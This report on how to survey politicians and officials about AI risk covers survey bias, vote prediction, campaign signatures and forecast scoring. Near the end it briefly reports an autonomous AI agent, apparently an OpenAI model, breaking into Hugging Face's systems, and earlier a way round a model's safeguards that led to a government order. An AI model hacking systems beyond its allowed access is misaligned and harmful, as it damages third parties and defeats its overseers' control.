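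The way researchers contact politicians also varies. In the 342 samples from eight large projects described earlier, they relied on face-to-face interviews in 98 and on the internet in 104. If Italian legislators answer an interviewer and Swedish legislators fill in a web form, the Italians may look more cautious only because they were talking to a person. Response rates also differ across countries.

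Researchers have a better chance of testing invariance with surveys of local officials, such as the European Panel of Local Officials, because there are so many people to ask. Britain has thousands of councillors, so the 9% who answered a survey in 2025 probably outnumbered the House of Commons. But officials with similar titles can have different jobs. A German mayor usually wins a direct election and runs the local administration, while a typical British councillor votes on decisions that a few colleagues have prepared. If German mayors worry more about AI in public services than British councillors do, their duties may explain the difference, not their country.

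### Officials in non-democracies

Comparisons with China or Russia are harder still. China's legislature almost always approves what the Communist Party leadership proposes, so its members are a poor match for American senators. Ministry and Party officials are closer equivalents, but outsiders can't easily approach them. Foreign organisations that want to run a survey in China have to hire a licensed Chinese firm and get official approval for questions on social matters, which gives the firm a reason to drop awkward questions before seeking approval.

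Researchers can sometimes survey Chinese officials, though. In 2017, Tianguang Meng, Jennifer Pan and Ping Yang published a survey experiment with 1,377 provincial and city-level leaders in China. It was about the leaders' openness to suggestions from citizens, a subject the government may have been happy for them to discuss. No comparable survey of Chinese officials' views on AI risk has been published.

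Candour is also likely to differ between countries, because the four conditions for distorted answers described earlier are all more likely to hold where the state can punish officials for disloyalty. Evidence from the general public is mixed. In China, Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) found that about 25 percentage points more people expressed support for the regime when asked directly than in list experiments. In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues used list experiments in 2015 and estimated support for Putin at around 80%, within 10 points of the direct answers.

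If bias differs between countries, officials' answers can differ even when their beliefs don't. Suppose 60% of Chinese officials and 40% of German officials say their government has AI risks under control. If fear adds 25 points to the Chinese figure and party loyalty adds 5 to the German one, the share who believe it is 35% in both countries.

Chinese officials may find AI a less dangerous subject than the regime itself. The Carnegie Endowment notes that China has begun to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, so an official who says they worry about loss of control isn't obviously contradicting the official position. But an official may also express that worry because the leadership has approved it, in which case the answer would be weaker evidence of personal belief than the same answer from a German backbencher. There is little reason to expect frank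 answers about AI and political content, where the official line is stricter.

A list experiment could measure the distortion if the authorities allowed one. With 1,377 officials and the assumptions used earlier, its margin of error would be about 11 points. It could detect a distortion as large as the one Robinson and Tannenberg found, but could easily miss one of 10 points.

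## Do stated beliefs predict what policymakers do?

Even a candid answer that means the same thing in every language is useful to a forecaster only if it helps predict what governments do. Marit Holm, the fictional member of parliament, says she would vote to license the largest AI models. For that to affect the law, someone has to bring a licensing bill to a vote, and her party has to let her support it.

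### Between a belief and a law

In many parliaments the government controls most of the timetable, so a bill that ministers don't support may never come to a vote. British backbenchers can introduce private members' bills, but these very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support, as Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains. A survey could therefore correctly find that most backbenchers want to restrict AI but still predict legislation poorly.

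When a bill does reach a vote, party leaders often tell members how to vote. Slapin, Kirkland and colleagues note in *Ideology, Grandstanding, and Strategic Party Disloyalty in British Parliament* (2017) that British parties typically compel MPs to support the party position whatever the MPs prefer. They also found that some MPs rebel to set themselves apart, so even a vote against the party isn't reliable evidence of belief. Leaders can enforce discipline more easily when they can see how each member voted. Benesch found that members of the Swiss upper house deviated from the party line significantly less often after a procedural change made their votes easier to observe.

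A later survey would pick up lobbying's effect on what policymakers believe, but not a change in what they do if their beliefs stayed the same. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum co-written by lgonza counted 530 meetings about AI between British ministers and industry or pro-AI groups from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department that leads on AI, industry meetings outnumbered all others by almost nine to one. The writers belong to a group that works with ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligent AI, but they took the figures from official disclosures. They acknowledge that meeting companies is part of a minister's job and doesn't prove undue influence.

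Some decisions involve no vote. An official who writes a regulator's guidance on AI may affect companies more than many backbenchers combined, but there is no voting record to compare with that official's survey answers.

### Matching answers to votes

Before Swiss elections, a website called Smartvote asks candidates dozens of policy questions so that voters can see who agrees with them. Schwarz, Schädel and Ladner (2009), in *The Strength of Promissory Representation*, compared the answers from 2003 and 2007 with votes in the lower house up to 2009. They found 34 votes on the same or nearly the same question as a Smartvote item, which gave them 4,944 pairs of an answer and a vote from 254 members. About 85% of the pairs matched. Smartvote reports that answers and votes mostly matched again between 2019 and 2023.

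Whether members voted in line with their answers depended above all on their party. Members whose answers had contradicted the majority of their party group voted with the group in about two thirds of cases, while those whose answers had agreed with the group hardly ever voted against their answers.

In an invented example that fits the published figures, 80 of 100 answers agree with the group's position and 20 don't. If 78 of the 80 and 7 of the 20 match how the legislators later vote, the answers predict 85 votes correctly. Predicting that everyone would follow the group would be right 91 times, for those 78 votes and the 13 cast with the group by legislators who had answered differently. However, the group's position may be unknown until it votes, and surveying its members is one way to estimate it. A legislator's answer may therefore be more useful as part of a group average than as a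 forecast of that legislator's own vote.

Members of the two main centre parties voted in line with their answers 73% and 77% of the time, compared with about 90% for Social Democrats and Greens. Newcomers changed position more often than incumbents. Members also voted in line with their answers more often when parliament published the vote, but this may be because 30 members could demand publication, and they may have done so when they knew they would keep their promises.

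Fivaz, Louwerse and Schwarz (2014), in *Keeping Promises*, left abstentions out of the Swiss data and got a match of 86.3%. They also compared Dutch parties' answers to two similar websites in 2006 with later votes in parliament:

| Who answered | Share of votes that matched |
|---|---|
| Swiss members of parliament | 86.3% |
| Dutch opposition parties | 81.6% |
| Dutch governing parties | 51.0% |
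| All Dutch parties | 72.2% |

The governing parties' own answers predicted their votes about as well as a coin toss would have. Fivaz and colleagues think this is mainly because governing parties reject opposition proposals even when they agree with the general idea. The Christian Democrats, for example, said before the election that they favoured more nuclear power. In government, they voted against both right-wing motions for more of it and left-wing motions for a moratorium on new plants.

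This makes policy harder to forecast, because governing parties have the most say over what becomes law. But most of the Dutch votes were on motions, and a party that rejects an opposition motion can still pass its own bill on the subject later. The 51% may therefore understate how well the answers predicted policy.

In the Swiss analysis by Fivaz and colleagues, the coefficient of −3.98 implies that the odds of a member changing position were about 53 times higher (e^3.98 ≈ 53) if the member disagreed with the party group. Fivaz and colleagues incorrectly give this as about 500 times. The corrected figure is close to the 40 that Schwarz and colleagues reported.

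Some of these answers may have been strategic, since some Swiss parties gave candidates guidelines for filling in the questionnaire. In a survey of candidates, 10% said they had largely followed the guidelines and another 45% said they had followed them on a few questions.

The 85% also covers only questions that reached a vote. The two Smartvote questionnaires had 143 questions in total, so the 34 matching votes cover about a quarter of them, although the second parliament still had two years left. A survey about AI would probably have the same problem, since Holm could answer the licensing question sincerely and never get to vote on it.

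*The Effects of Party and Preferences on Congressional Roll-Call Voting* (Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart, 2001) compared US House members' survey answers from 1996 and 1998 with their votes in three Congresses. Both party and personal preferences helped predict votes, but party had an effect of its own on only about 40% of them. Party mattered most often on close votes, procedural votes and the parties' key issues. It mattered least often on matters of conscience, such as abortion, and on issues that cut across the main political divide, such as gun control. Survey answers should therefore predict votes on AI best while the parties have not made it a key issue, though a close vote would still bring party pressure.

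Tausanovitch and Warshaw (2017), in *Estimating Candidates’ Political Orientation in a Polarized Congress*, tested six ways of placing candidates on a left–right scale, including questionnaires from the organisation that ran those surveys. All six separated Democrats from Republicans, but predicted votes little better than party labels did. The Swiss study's much closer match is compatible with this, because party alone would also have predicted most Swiss votes, and because the Swiss researchers matched each answer to a vote on the same question, while Tausanovitch and Warshaw used an overall score.

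Legislators' own views still seem more useful than their voters' views for predicting how they vote. Matsusaka (2025) found that American state legislators mostly vote according to their own ideology, whatever their constituents prefer. But ideology here means a broad left–right position, which may be a weak predictor of a legislator's view on losing control of AI.

Legislators also have more information when they vote than a survey question provides. Hill and Huber (2019) asked citizens how they would vote on bills that had come before legislators. When the researchers added information that legislators readily have, some of it about the parties, the answers became less centrist and closer to legislators' votes. Likewise, a legislator who answers a question about an AI bill without knowing who supports it may change position once party leaders announce theirs.

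None of the AI surveys described earlier links a legislator's answer to a later vote, so nobody knows whether the Swiss figure of 85% would hold for AI risk. It would probably be lower, because Swiss members stuck to strong preferences more than weak ones, Dutch parties voted more consistently on issues they cared about, and Holm ranks AI risk ninth out of ten.

### What a click on an email shows

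Researchers can also observe policymakers without asking for their opinions. *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes an experiment that Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, who also worked on the survey of 129 state legislators' offices, ran with an AI think tank in late 2021. They emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails contained a story, some expert information, and some only a description of the organisation. Each email also stressed either technological competition or the ethics of AI.

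One story was about growing competition between the United States and China. Another was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. The researchers recorded who clicked on links to more material and who registered for or attended a webinar.

Compared with emails that only described the organisation, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* gives a rounder figure of 30% for stories. These are relative increases, so the absolute change may be small. If 50 of every 1,000 offices responded to the basic email, a 34% increase would mean that 67 responded to a story.

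The experiment covered offices that would never fill in a questionnaire, and recipients didn't know that researchers were counting their clicks, so they had no reason to misrepresent their interest. But a click shows only that someone in the office, quite possibly an aide, wanted to see more. That person might be afraid of AI, hope to attract an AI company to the district, or need material for a speech. Clicks can also come from security software that opens links to check them. This would make interest look more common than it is, though it wouldn't favour one type of email.

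Most survey respondents put AI's social and ethical risks ahead of its benefits, but in the experiment, legislators' offices engaged equally with emails about ethics and emails about competition. The 129 offices that answered the survey may have been unusual, or people who consider ethics the bigger concern may be just as willing to read about China.

Offices in states with less experience of AI engaged more with both stories and expert information. Some may have clicked because they had no view yet. Engagement can therefore help advocates decide what to send and help forecasters see which offices are paying attention, but it can't show what those offices believe.

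### The ControlAI statement

Signing a public statement takes more commitment than clicking a link. ControlAI asks British legislators to sign one. Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. They agree that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and they call on the UK to keep its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

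Signatories don't have to consider extinction likely, because the first part of the statement only describes what other people have said. A Labour MP could sign mainly because Labour itself had promised regulation.

ControlAI started contacting legislators in December 2024 with about three staff on the campaign and no parliamentary contacts. The staff requested meetings, explained the risk of extinction and asked for a signature. García Martínez writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that just over a third of the legislators briefed by mid-May 2025 were MPs, a similar share were in the House of Lords, and the rest were from the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

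By 5 May 2026 the campaign had 125 signatures from more than 160 meetings, according to lgonza. Of the signatories, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the other legislatures. About 48.5% of legislators who didn't already support the campaign signed after a meeting.

These numbers can produce very different estimates of how common the view is:

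| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| About 46 signatories among 650 MPs | 7% |
| Signatories as a share of "all parliamentarians", as given in the post | 8.9% |
| Legislators who signed after a meeting | 48.5% |

The first figure counts every MP whom ControlAI never reached as disagreeing. The second seems to divide all 125 signatories by the membership of the Commons and Lords alone, even though 32 signatories sit elsewhere. The third covers only people who agreed to a meeting and had just heard campaigners argue one side. Even that figure could understate private agreement, since some legislators may share the concern but avoid signing statements.

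A rising total doesn't show that concern is growing either, because it partly reflects how many meetings three people can hold. A total can also fall without anyone changing their mind. The Conservative Environment Network, a group of MPs who support broad environmental principles, shrank from more than 130 MPs to 49 after the 2024 election, when the Conservatives lost most of their seats.

Signatures are more convincing as evidence of commitment, because colleagues, journalists and opponents can hold them against the signatories. Some signatories went further. The House of Lords held two debates on superintelligence and extinction risk. On 18 March 2026, MPs tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, drafted it with the organisation's input. Eleven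 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it, including at least two signatories. Even if all eleven had signed the statement, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who had signed by May.

In September 2026 Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which would ban the development of superintelligent AI in the UK. It would also restrict and monitor work leading up to such systems, create criminal offences punishable by fines or prison, and require the government to seek a global ban. Out-Law reports that ControlAI drew up the bill. As a private member's bill, it is unlikely to pass.

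These events don't prove that signatures predict action. ControlAI helped to write both the amendment and the bill, so they are later stages of the same campaign. A better test would compare how signatories and similar MPs who didn't sign vote on a proposal that ControlAI had no part in writing.

Earlier campaigns show that signatures can precede a law but don't guarantee one. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, launched in May 2005, got 412 MPs (64%) to sign a parliamentary motion calling for a climate law, and the Climate Change Act passed in November 2008. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, had the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers after about five and a half years and was still campaigning. Far more MPs supported each of these campaigns than supported ControlAI's, which had about 46. The post covers well-known and relatively successful campaigns, so a typical campaign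 probably achieves less.

Someone can sign without opposing AI in general. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) interviewed Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who is leading the campaign there. She wanted the government to recognise superintelligence as a threat, but also wanted "serious and significant investment" in British AI. A forecaster who expected signatories to oppose AI funding would probably be wrong about her.

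### Counting speeches, hearings and bills

Parliamentary records cover every member, including those who ignore surveys and campaigners, and they go back to before ChatGPT. Researchers can count how often legislators mention AI in speeches, hold hearings on it or introduce bills, but it is hard to tell what a mention means.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, keeps a list of what legislatures have done about AI. IPU's *Parliamentary actions on AI policy* (2025) covered 68 countries by May 2026. Anyone who turned it into a count would give equal weight to entries such as these:

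| Country | Action | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| China | Government report to the 2025 legislative session | More state support and investment in AI |
| Colombia | Bill introduced in 2024 | Tax incentives for companies that train staff in AI |
| Argentina | Bill introduced in March 2026 | Protecting children from profiling and manipulation |
| Cyprus | Law adopted in March 2026 | Banning AI imitations of people without their consent |

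The first two reflect enthusiasm and the other two reflect concern, and none of the four is about loss of control, so a count would measure only attention.

Counting bills can give a misleading picture of which places regulate AI most. Brazil's Congress was considering more than 40 AI bills, but the IPU notes that the EU's AI Act reduces the need for member states to pass their own laws, so their parliaments may have few AI bills because EU law already covers AI.

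Searching for words that suggest worry is of limited help, because the worry may not be about AI risk. At a US House hearing in June 2025, a speaker warned that American technology was helping China's AI ambitions and promoted a bill to track advanced chips (U.S. Congress, 2025). A search for "AI" close to "threat" would find this speech, but the threat it described was China. Someone worried about China might well oppose safety rules that slow American companies down.

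Researchers can reduce confusion by sorting texts by theme. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, classified about five million public Twitter messages about AI, along with messages from members of Congress between 2017 and 2020, by whether they framed AI in economic, geopolitical or ethical terms. Members of Congress tended to pay more attention to AI after the public did, but when he separated the themes, the public influenced Congress only when it discussed economics.

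A rise in legislators' messages about AI could reflect what their voters have been posting rather than a change in their own views. Sorting the messages by theme also doesn't show which side a legislator is on, since a message about ethics might call for new rules or praise American companies for their principles.

Reading each text in full would solve that problem but would still show only what legislators choose to say in public. A careful reader of Holm's one speech on AI would wrongly place her among the most worried members of her parliament.

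## What survey design would give forecasts of AI policy a sound basis?

Surveys, signatures and speeches mostly record what legislators think, but legislators don't make every decision a forecaster cares about. In June 2026, for example, the US government made the AI company Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models without involving Congress. It used export controls, which restrict what companies may supply to foreigners. A good survey design therefore starts with the decision to be forecast and then identifies the people who will make it.

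### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a general-use version of its Mythos model, on 9 June. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the company had told the government about the release several times and the government did not object. On the evening of 11 June Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called senior officials about a way round the model's safeguards. At least five other companies called. Officials spent hours the next day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model, and at about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent the company a letter imposing export controls. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access.

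The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), it required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, wherever they were. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. The German broadcaster DW reported that Commerce lifted the controls about three weeks later.

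Very few people took part. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, names three officials in the calls with Anthropic: Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. Several committee members objected, but only after the event. Even a perfect survey of every member of Congress on 11 June would not have helped a forecaster predict what happened on the 12th.

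The Institute for Security and Technology's survey, which was under way at the time, did reach people from the executive branch. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that 33% of respondents had worked in the Executive Office of the President, 17% in or for Congress and 9% in the Commerce Department. The Commerce group is about ten people, some of whom may have left the department years ago.

A survey of officials' general attitudes would probably have led to the wrong forecast even with better coverage. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) contrasts the order with the administration's loudly "hands off" approach to AI model exports until then. Officials who disliked AI regulation in general were still willing to stop one model within a day. A question about a specific situation might have worked better, such as what an official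 would do if a company reported that a newly released model could help hackers. Asking which powers officials were considering might also have helped, since Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks earlier over a different matter. But an official planning such a step is unlikely to tell a pollster.

| Decision to forecast | Whose beliefs matter most | What a survey can do |
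|---|---|---|
| A bill in the US House | The leaders and committee chairs who schedule it, then all 435 members | Invite everyone and report the leaders separately |
| Detailed rules under an existing law | A few dozen officials, often in one agency | Invite all of them, but publish little detail |
| An emergency order to one company | Perhaps ten people | Ask their former colleagues how they would react to described events |

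### Whom to chase

Legislators are easy to list. Researchers can list the officials who handle AI by starting from organisation charts and consultation documents, then asking each person who else would have to approve a decision. The Institute for Security and Technology recruited some people for its survey through respondents' suggestions. It could instead have added the suggested names to a list and drawn from it at random. This would be worth trying even though officials are hard to reach. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) reports that Bridget Williams, an associate director at the Forecasting Research Institute, said at the survey's launch event that her institute had found this group very difficult to reach in the past.

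Researchers can invite every member of a 435-seat chamber, so random selection is most useful for choosing which nonrespondents to follow up with. Suppose 65 members answer the first emails and paper letters. The researchers draw 60 names at random from the other 370 and spend most of their remaining budget on them, phoning their staff and offering a ten-minute interview. If 35 of them answer, the survey has 100 replies, and those 35 give some idea of how the members who ignored the first invitation differ from those who accepted it. Following up with the members who seem friendliest would produce more replies for the same money but would not allow this comparison.

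### What to ask

The questionnaire should be short and ask about events that will visibly happen or not happen by a fixed date. It should also ask how answers depend on the party, since Swiss members who disagreed with their party group usually voted with it anyway. Marit Holm, the fictional member of parliament, might answer like this:

| Question | Holm's answer |
|---|---|
| How likely is it that parliament will hold a final vote on licensing the largest AI models by 31 December 2028? | 10% |
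| How would you vote if it were held next week? | For |
| How would you vote if your party's leaders opposed the bill? | Against |

A newspaper would print the second answer, but the third is probably more useful to a forecaster. The first can be scored in 2029, when it will be known whether the vote took place. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is a precedent from another subject. Bright Line Watch surveys political scientists about American democracy and compares their probabilities for specified events with forecasts from the website Metaculus and from AI systems. Policymakers could likewise answer questions from a forecasting site, provided that researchers record the date of every forecast.

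List experiments need more people than one chamber can supply, and anchoring vignettes are worth the space mainly in surveys that compare countries.

### Going back to the same people

Support for AI regulation among American local officials rose from 56% in 2022 to 74% in 2023, and Hatz and colleagues think it reasonable to expect more such jumps as AI advances. Their two waves questioned different officials, so very different movements could lie behind the rise. Here are two, for 100 invented officials:

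| | Supporters in 2022 | Turned to support | Stopped supporting | Supporters in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady conversion | 56 | 18 | 0 | 74 |
| Churn | 56 | 34 | 16 | 74 |

In the first case, 18 officials changed their minds and the others kept their views. In the second, half of the officials switched sides, and another scare or success story could easily move them again. A forecaster can reasonably expect the 74% to last only in the first case. Only a panel survey, which questions the same people each time, can distinguish the two cases.

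A panel, which surveys the same officials each time, can also measure change more precisely than separate samples. With separate samples of 100 officials in each year, the margin of error on the 18-point rise is 13 points. With a panel of 100, it is about 8 points if officials change their views in only one direction, but this advantage disappears if many switch in each direction.

The closest AI equivalent to such a panel is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes it as a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers, among others. It started in the summer of 2025 and first repeated one of its opening questions in spring 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). It shows that busy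 specialists will keep answering, though serving legislators may be less willing to.

Panel surveys lose respondents over time. A panel of US House members also loses those who leave office, and every seat is up for election every two years, so researchers have to add new members after each election. Repeated questions may make respondents pay more attention to AI than their colleagues do, so each wave should include a few members who have never answered before.

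### The two-week retest

A panel that returns after a year can't distinguish a changed belief from a careless answer. To do that, researchers should put the main questions again to some respondents after two or three weeks, when most will have forgotten their exact answers but few will have changed their minds. If beliefs haven't moved and the errors in the two answers are unrelated, the correlation between the answers estimates reliability:

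*reliability = 1 − (variance of the noise / variance of the answers)*

If officials' probabilities for an event have a standard deviation of 30 points, and noise alone would produce one of 15, reliability is 1 − 15²/30² = 0.75. An observed test-retest correlation of 0.75 among 60 people has a 95% interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.84, which is wide but still narrow enough to tell a usable question from a poor one.

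At a reliability of 0.75, with a standard measurement error of 15 points, one person's answer will typically shift by about √2 × 15 = 21 points between interviews even if their belief hasn't changed. One respondent's move from 20% in March to 40% in September is therefore very weak evidence of a change in belief, but a 20-point rise in the average of 100 respondents is too large to be explained by this error.

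Three waves allow a further check. The sociologist David Heise showed in 1969 that, if reliability stays constant and beliefs drift gradually, it can be worked out from the correlations between waves:

*reliability = (r₁₂ × r₂₃) / r₁₃*

If successive waves of a survey correlate at 0.60 and the first and third at 0.48, reliability is 0.60² / 0.48 = 0.75. The beliefs themselves then correlate at 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.8 from one wave to the next. By the same formula, practically all the instability in Converse's data on electric power and housing comes from noise rather than changing minds.

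No published AI survey of policymakers has included a retest. A retest is the easiest part of this design to carry out, because the respondents have already agreed to take part and each needs only five minutes.

### How quickly answers go out of date

The Institute for Security and Technology closed its survey on 15 July 2026. The next day Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems (Cyber Daily, *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident*, 2026). The following Tuesday OpenAI said its own models were responsible (Fatimah, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, 2026). More incidents surfaced over the next few weeks. In the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results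 and suggested using the findings as a baseline.

The survey answers can serve as a baseline only if someone repeats the questions. The institute could put five of them to the same 111 people now, if it kept a confidential record of who gave which answers. If 70 replied and individual answers typically moved up or down by 21 points, as in the example above, the average change would have a margin of error of about 5 points. A new convenience sample would give a much worse comparison, because any difference could come from whom the institute happened to invite.

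Survey answers become outdated in two ways. News can shift everyone's beliefs together, which makes the average wrong but leaves the most worried members still the most worried. Members' beliefs can also drift separately. If their beliefs now correlate at 0.8 with their beliefs six months later, and keep drifting at that rate, the correlation falls to about 0.4 after two years, and a list of the members most likely to back a bill will be much less useful. Resurveying a small random sample can correct the first problem, but correcting the second requires resurveying everyone.

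Rolling fieldwork spreads the interviews over time. This is how it compares with a one-off survey for 600 local officials:

| | One-off | Rolling |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 600 in May | 50 a month for a year |
| Margin of error for one month's figure | 4 points | 14 points |
| Effect of an event in the middle of the year | Invisible | Measurable to within about 8 points |
| Main weakness | May be out of date by June | The annual average mixes different conditions |

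Rolling fieldwork works only if researchers randomly assign the month in which each person is invited. The Institute for Security and Technology's survey ran for eleven weeks that included the launch of Mythos 5 and the June order, but respondents partly chose when to answer. Late respondents may have been busier or less interested in AI, so comparing them with early respondents would not isolate the effect of the order.

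A single chamber has too few members to split a survey by month. If 100 House members replied over a year, there would be about eight replies a month. Two short survey waves a year would be better, with a five-question version ready to go out within days of a major incident.

### From 55% support to a forecast

Suppose 100 of the 435 members of the House answer, and 55 say they would vote for a bill requiring tests of advanced AI models. If the 100 were a random sample, the standard error would be

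*√(0.55 × 0.45 / 100) × √((435 − 100) / (435 − 1)) = 0.044*

or 4.4 percentage points. Support is 5 points above half, which is 1.14 standard errors. For a forecaster who had no view beforehand, that means an 87% chance that a majority of the House supports the bill.

But the 100 aren't a random sample and may not be candid. Suppose the forecaster thinks the resulting bias could go either way and gives it a standard deviation of 8 points. The total uncertainty is then

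*√(4.4² + 8²) = 9.1 points*

and the lead is only 0.55 of that, which gives a 71% chance. Eight points is a judgement, not a measurement, and a fairly mild one, since the example of the 650-seat parliament produced an error of 18 points from ordinary differences in who replied. The result depends on it heavily:

| Assumption | Chance that a majority supports the bill |
|---|---|
| Sampling error only | 87% |
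| Bias with a standard deviation of 4 points | 80% |
| Bias with a standard deviation of 8 points | 71% |
| The same bias, but 300 replies instead of 100 | 73% |
| The same bias, and replies expected to overstate support by 5 points | 50% |

Tripling the number of replies adds 2 points if the bias stays the same, while halving the bias adds 9. This is the case for spending money on the random follow-up. Say that 39 of the 65 members who replied at once supported the bill (60%), and 16 of the 35 who had to be chased (46%). That still makes 55 out of 100. But the 35 stand for all 370 members who ignored the first invitation, so the estimate for the House is

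*(39 + 370 × 16/35) / 435 = 48%*

with a standard error of about 7 points, and the chance of a majority is 38%. The same 55 supporters would justify a forecast of 87% or 38%, depending on what the researchers know about how they found them. Even the 38% assumes that the 25 members who still refused are like the 35 who gave in.

A bill with majority support may still not become law. If there is a 15% chance that the leaders schedule a vote, multiplying gives a 13% chance of passage with the naive 87% estimate of the chance of majority support and 11% with the more careful 71%, a difference that hardly justifies a survey. This calculation is too crude, since leaders are more likely to schedule a bill they expect to pass, but it shows that the leaders' intentions matter more here than a more precise estimate of members' support. The bill would also need the approval of the Senate and the president.

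### Testing surveys against scored forecasts

People have already made public forecasts of AI policy and received scores for them. The RAND Forecasting Initiative collected probabilities from several thousand analysts, experts and members of the public until the programme ended, and its archive is still available. The crowd's final forecasts gave a 1% chance that the U.S. federal government would enact legislation substantively regulating AI before 1 January 2026, and a 5% chance that the United States would implement new or expanded export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or model weights in 2025, and neither happened.

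A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecast scores 0, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. The two final forecasts score 0.0001 and 0.0025, which is excellent, but they were made when there was hardly any time left for the events to happen.

The same crowd was far less sure five months earlier. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*, a page listing one participant's forecasts, shows that the consensus on export controls fell by 46 points between 31 July and early December, to 10%. The July consensus was therefore 56%, which scores 0.31, worse than a coin toss. The shorter time remaining is enough to explain much of the fall. If an event has a 56% chance of happening over five months and is equally likely on any day, then with 26 days left,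 the chance that it will still happen is about 13%. Survey data would be most valuable in July, when the crowd had little information, so a fair test should compare forecasts made months ahead.

The wording of the questions limits what such tests can cover. The programme also asked *Will the United States government implement new or expanded export controls* (2025) on frontier AI by 31 July 2026, and it counted only controls that apply broadly, so an order to a single company doesn't seem to qualify. A forecaster could have answered "no", received a good score and missed one of the year's most important AI decisions. Commerce also doesn't publish letters of this kind, so outsiders may never hear about some of the outcomes they are trying to predict.

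Other questions are easy to get right for different reasons. On Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will the US Senate pass "reconciliation" legislation* (2025), which concerned legislation containing a moratorium on state AI rules, the crowd forecast stood at 3% and hadn't moved for a month. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium in July 2025, so the forecast may only have reflected that vote.

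Researchers can compare a survey with a prediction market only if the survey asks for probabilities. In April 2026, 11% of the senior congressional aides in Punchbowl's poll thought a federal AI framework likely to pass in the current Congress. In March, the Manifold prediction market *Will a federal law that preempts state-level AI regulation pass* stood at 24% for such a law by the end of that Congress. The 11% is the share of aides who thought passage likely, not their estimate of its probability. If every aide had put the chance at 24%, none would have called it likely and the poll would have reported 0%.

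Questions that resolve further in the future leave time to survey officials before the outcome is known. Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025) records a 35% forecast that a federal law, regulation or executive order will require safety checks on AI models before 20 January 2029. Researchers could ask officials for their own probability now and score both forecasts against the outcome in 2029.

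One question would prove little, however. If one forecaster gave 87% and another gave 71% to each of a long series of independent events whose true probability was 71%, the second forecaster's average Brier score would be lower by only 0.026. It would take about 125 questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. Congress votes on far fewer AI bills than that. State legislatures might provide enough, since they introduced 191 AI bills in 2023, by the count that Hatz and colleagues cite, and 14 of them became law that year. But a forecaster who gave each of those bills a 7% chance would have had an average Brier score of 0.07, and forecasts based on survey data would have to improve on that.

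Researchers can learn more from a vote by comparing each legislator's answers with that legislator's votes, as the Swiss studies did. Before fieldwork starts, they should publish a plan that says which question goes with which kind of vote and how they will treat abstentions and "unsure" answers. Only 34 votes matched the 143 Swiss questions, so a researcher who chose the matches afterwards could find almost any result. The plan should also name the rival forecast, which is that everyone votes with their party. That forecast requires no survey, so a survey is worth paying for only if it predicts votes more accurately.

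### Time, money and names

The Institute for Security and Technology's questionnaire took each of 111 officials 30 to 50 minutes, or 56 to 93 hours in total, and its honoraria would have come to $16,650 if everyone had claimed one. Two ten-minute waves a year and a five-minute retest would take at most 25 minutes from each person. That leaves room for about a dozen questions, so the survey would omit most of the subjects that the institute covered, but it would measure a few things well, which is more useful for forecasting.

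Confidentiality is harder, because the people running a panel have to know who its respondents are, and so does anyone who wants to match answers to votes. Usually the survey team gets answers labeled with code numbers, while a separate custodian, such as a university data archive, keeps the list of names. But votes are public, and a member's votes on a few dozen bills, combined with party and region, will often match nobody else's, so a journalist with the file could work out who said what even without the names. The custodian should do the matching and hand back only aggregate results, such as the share of answers that agreed with later votes.

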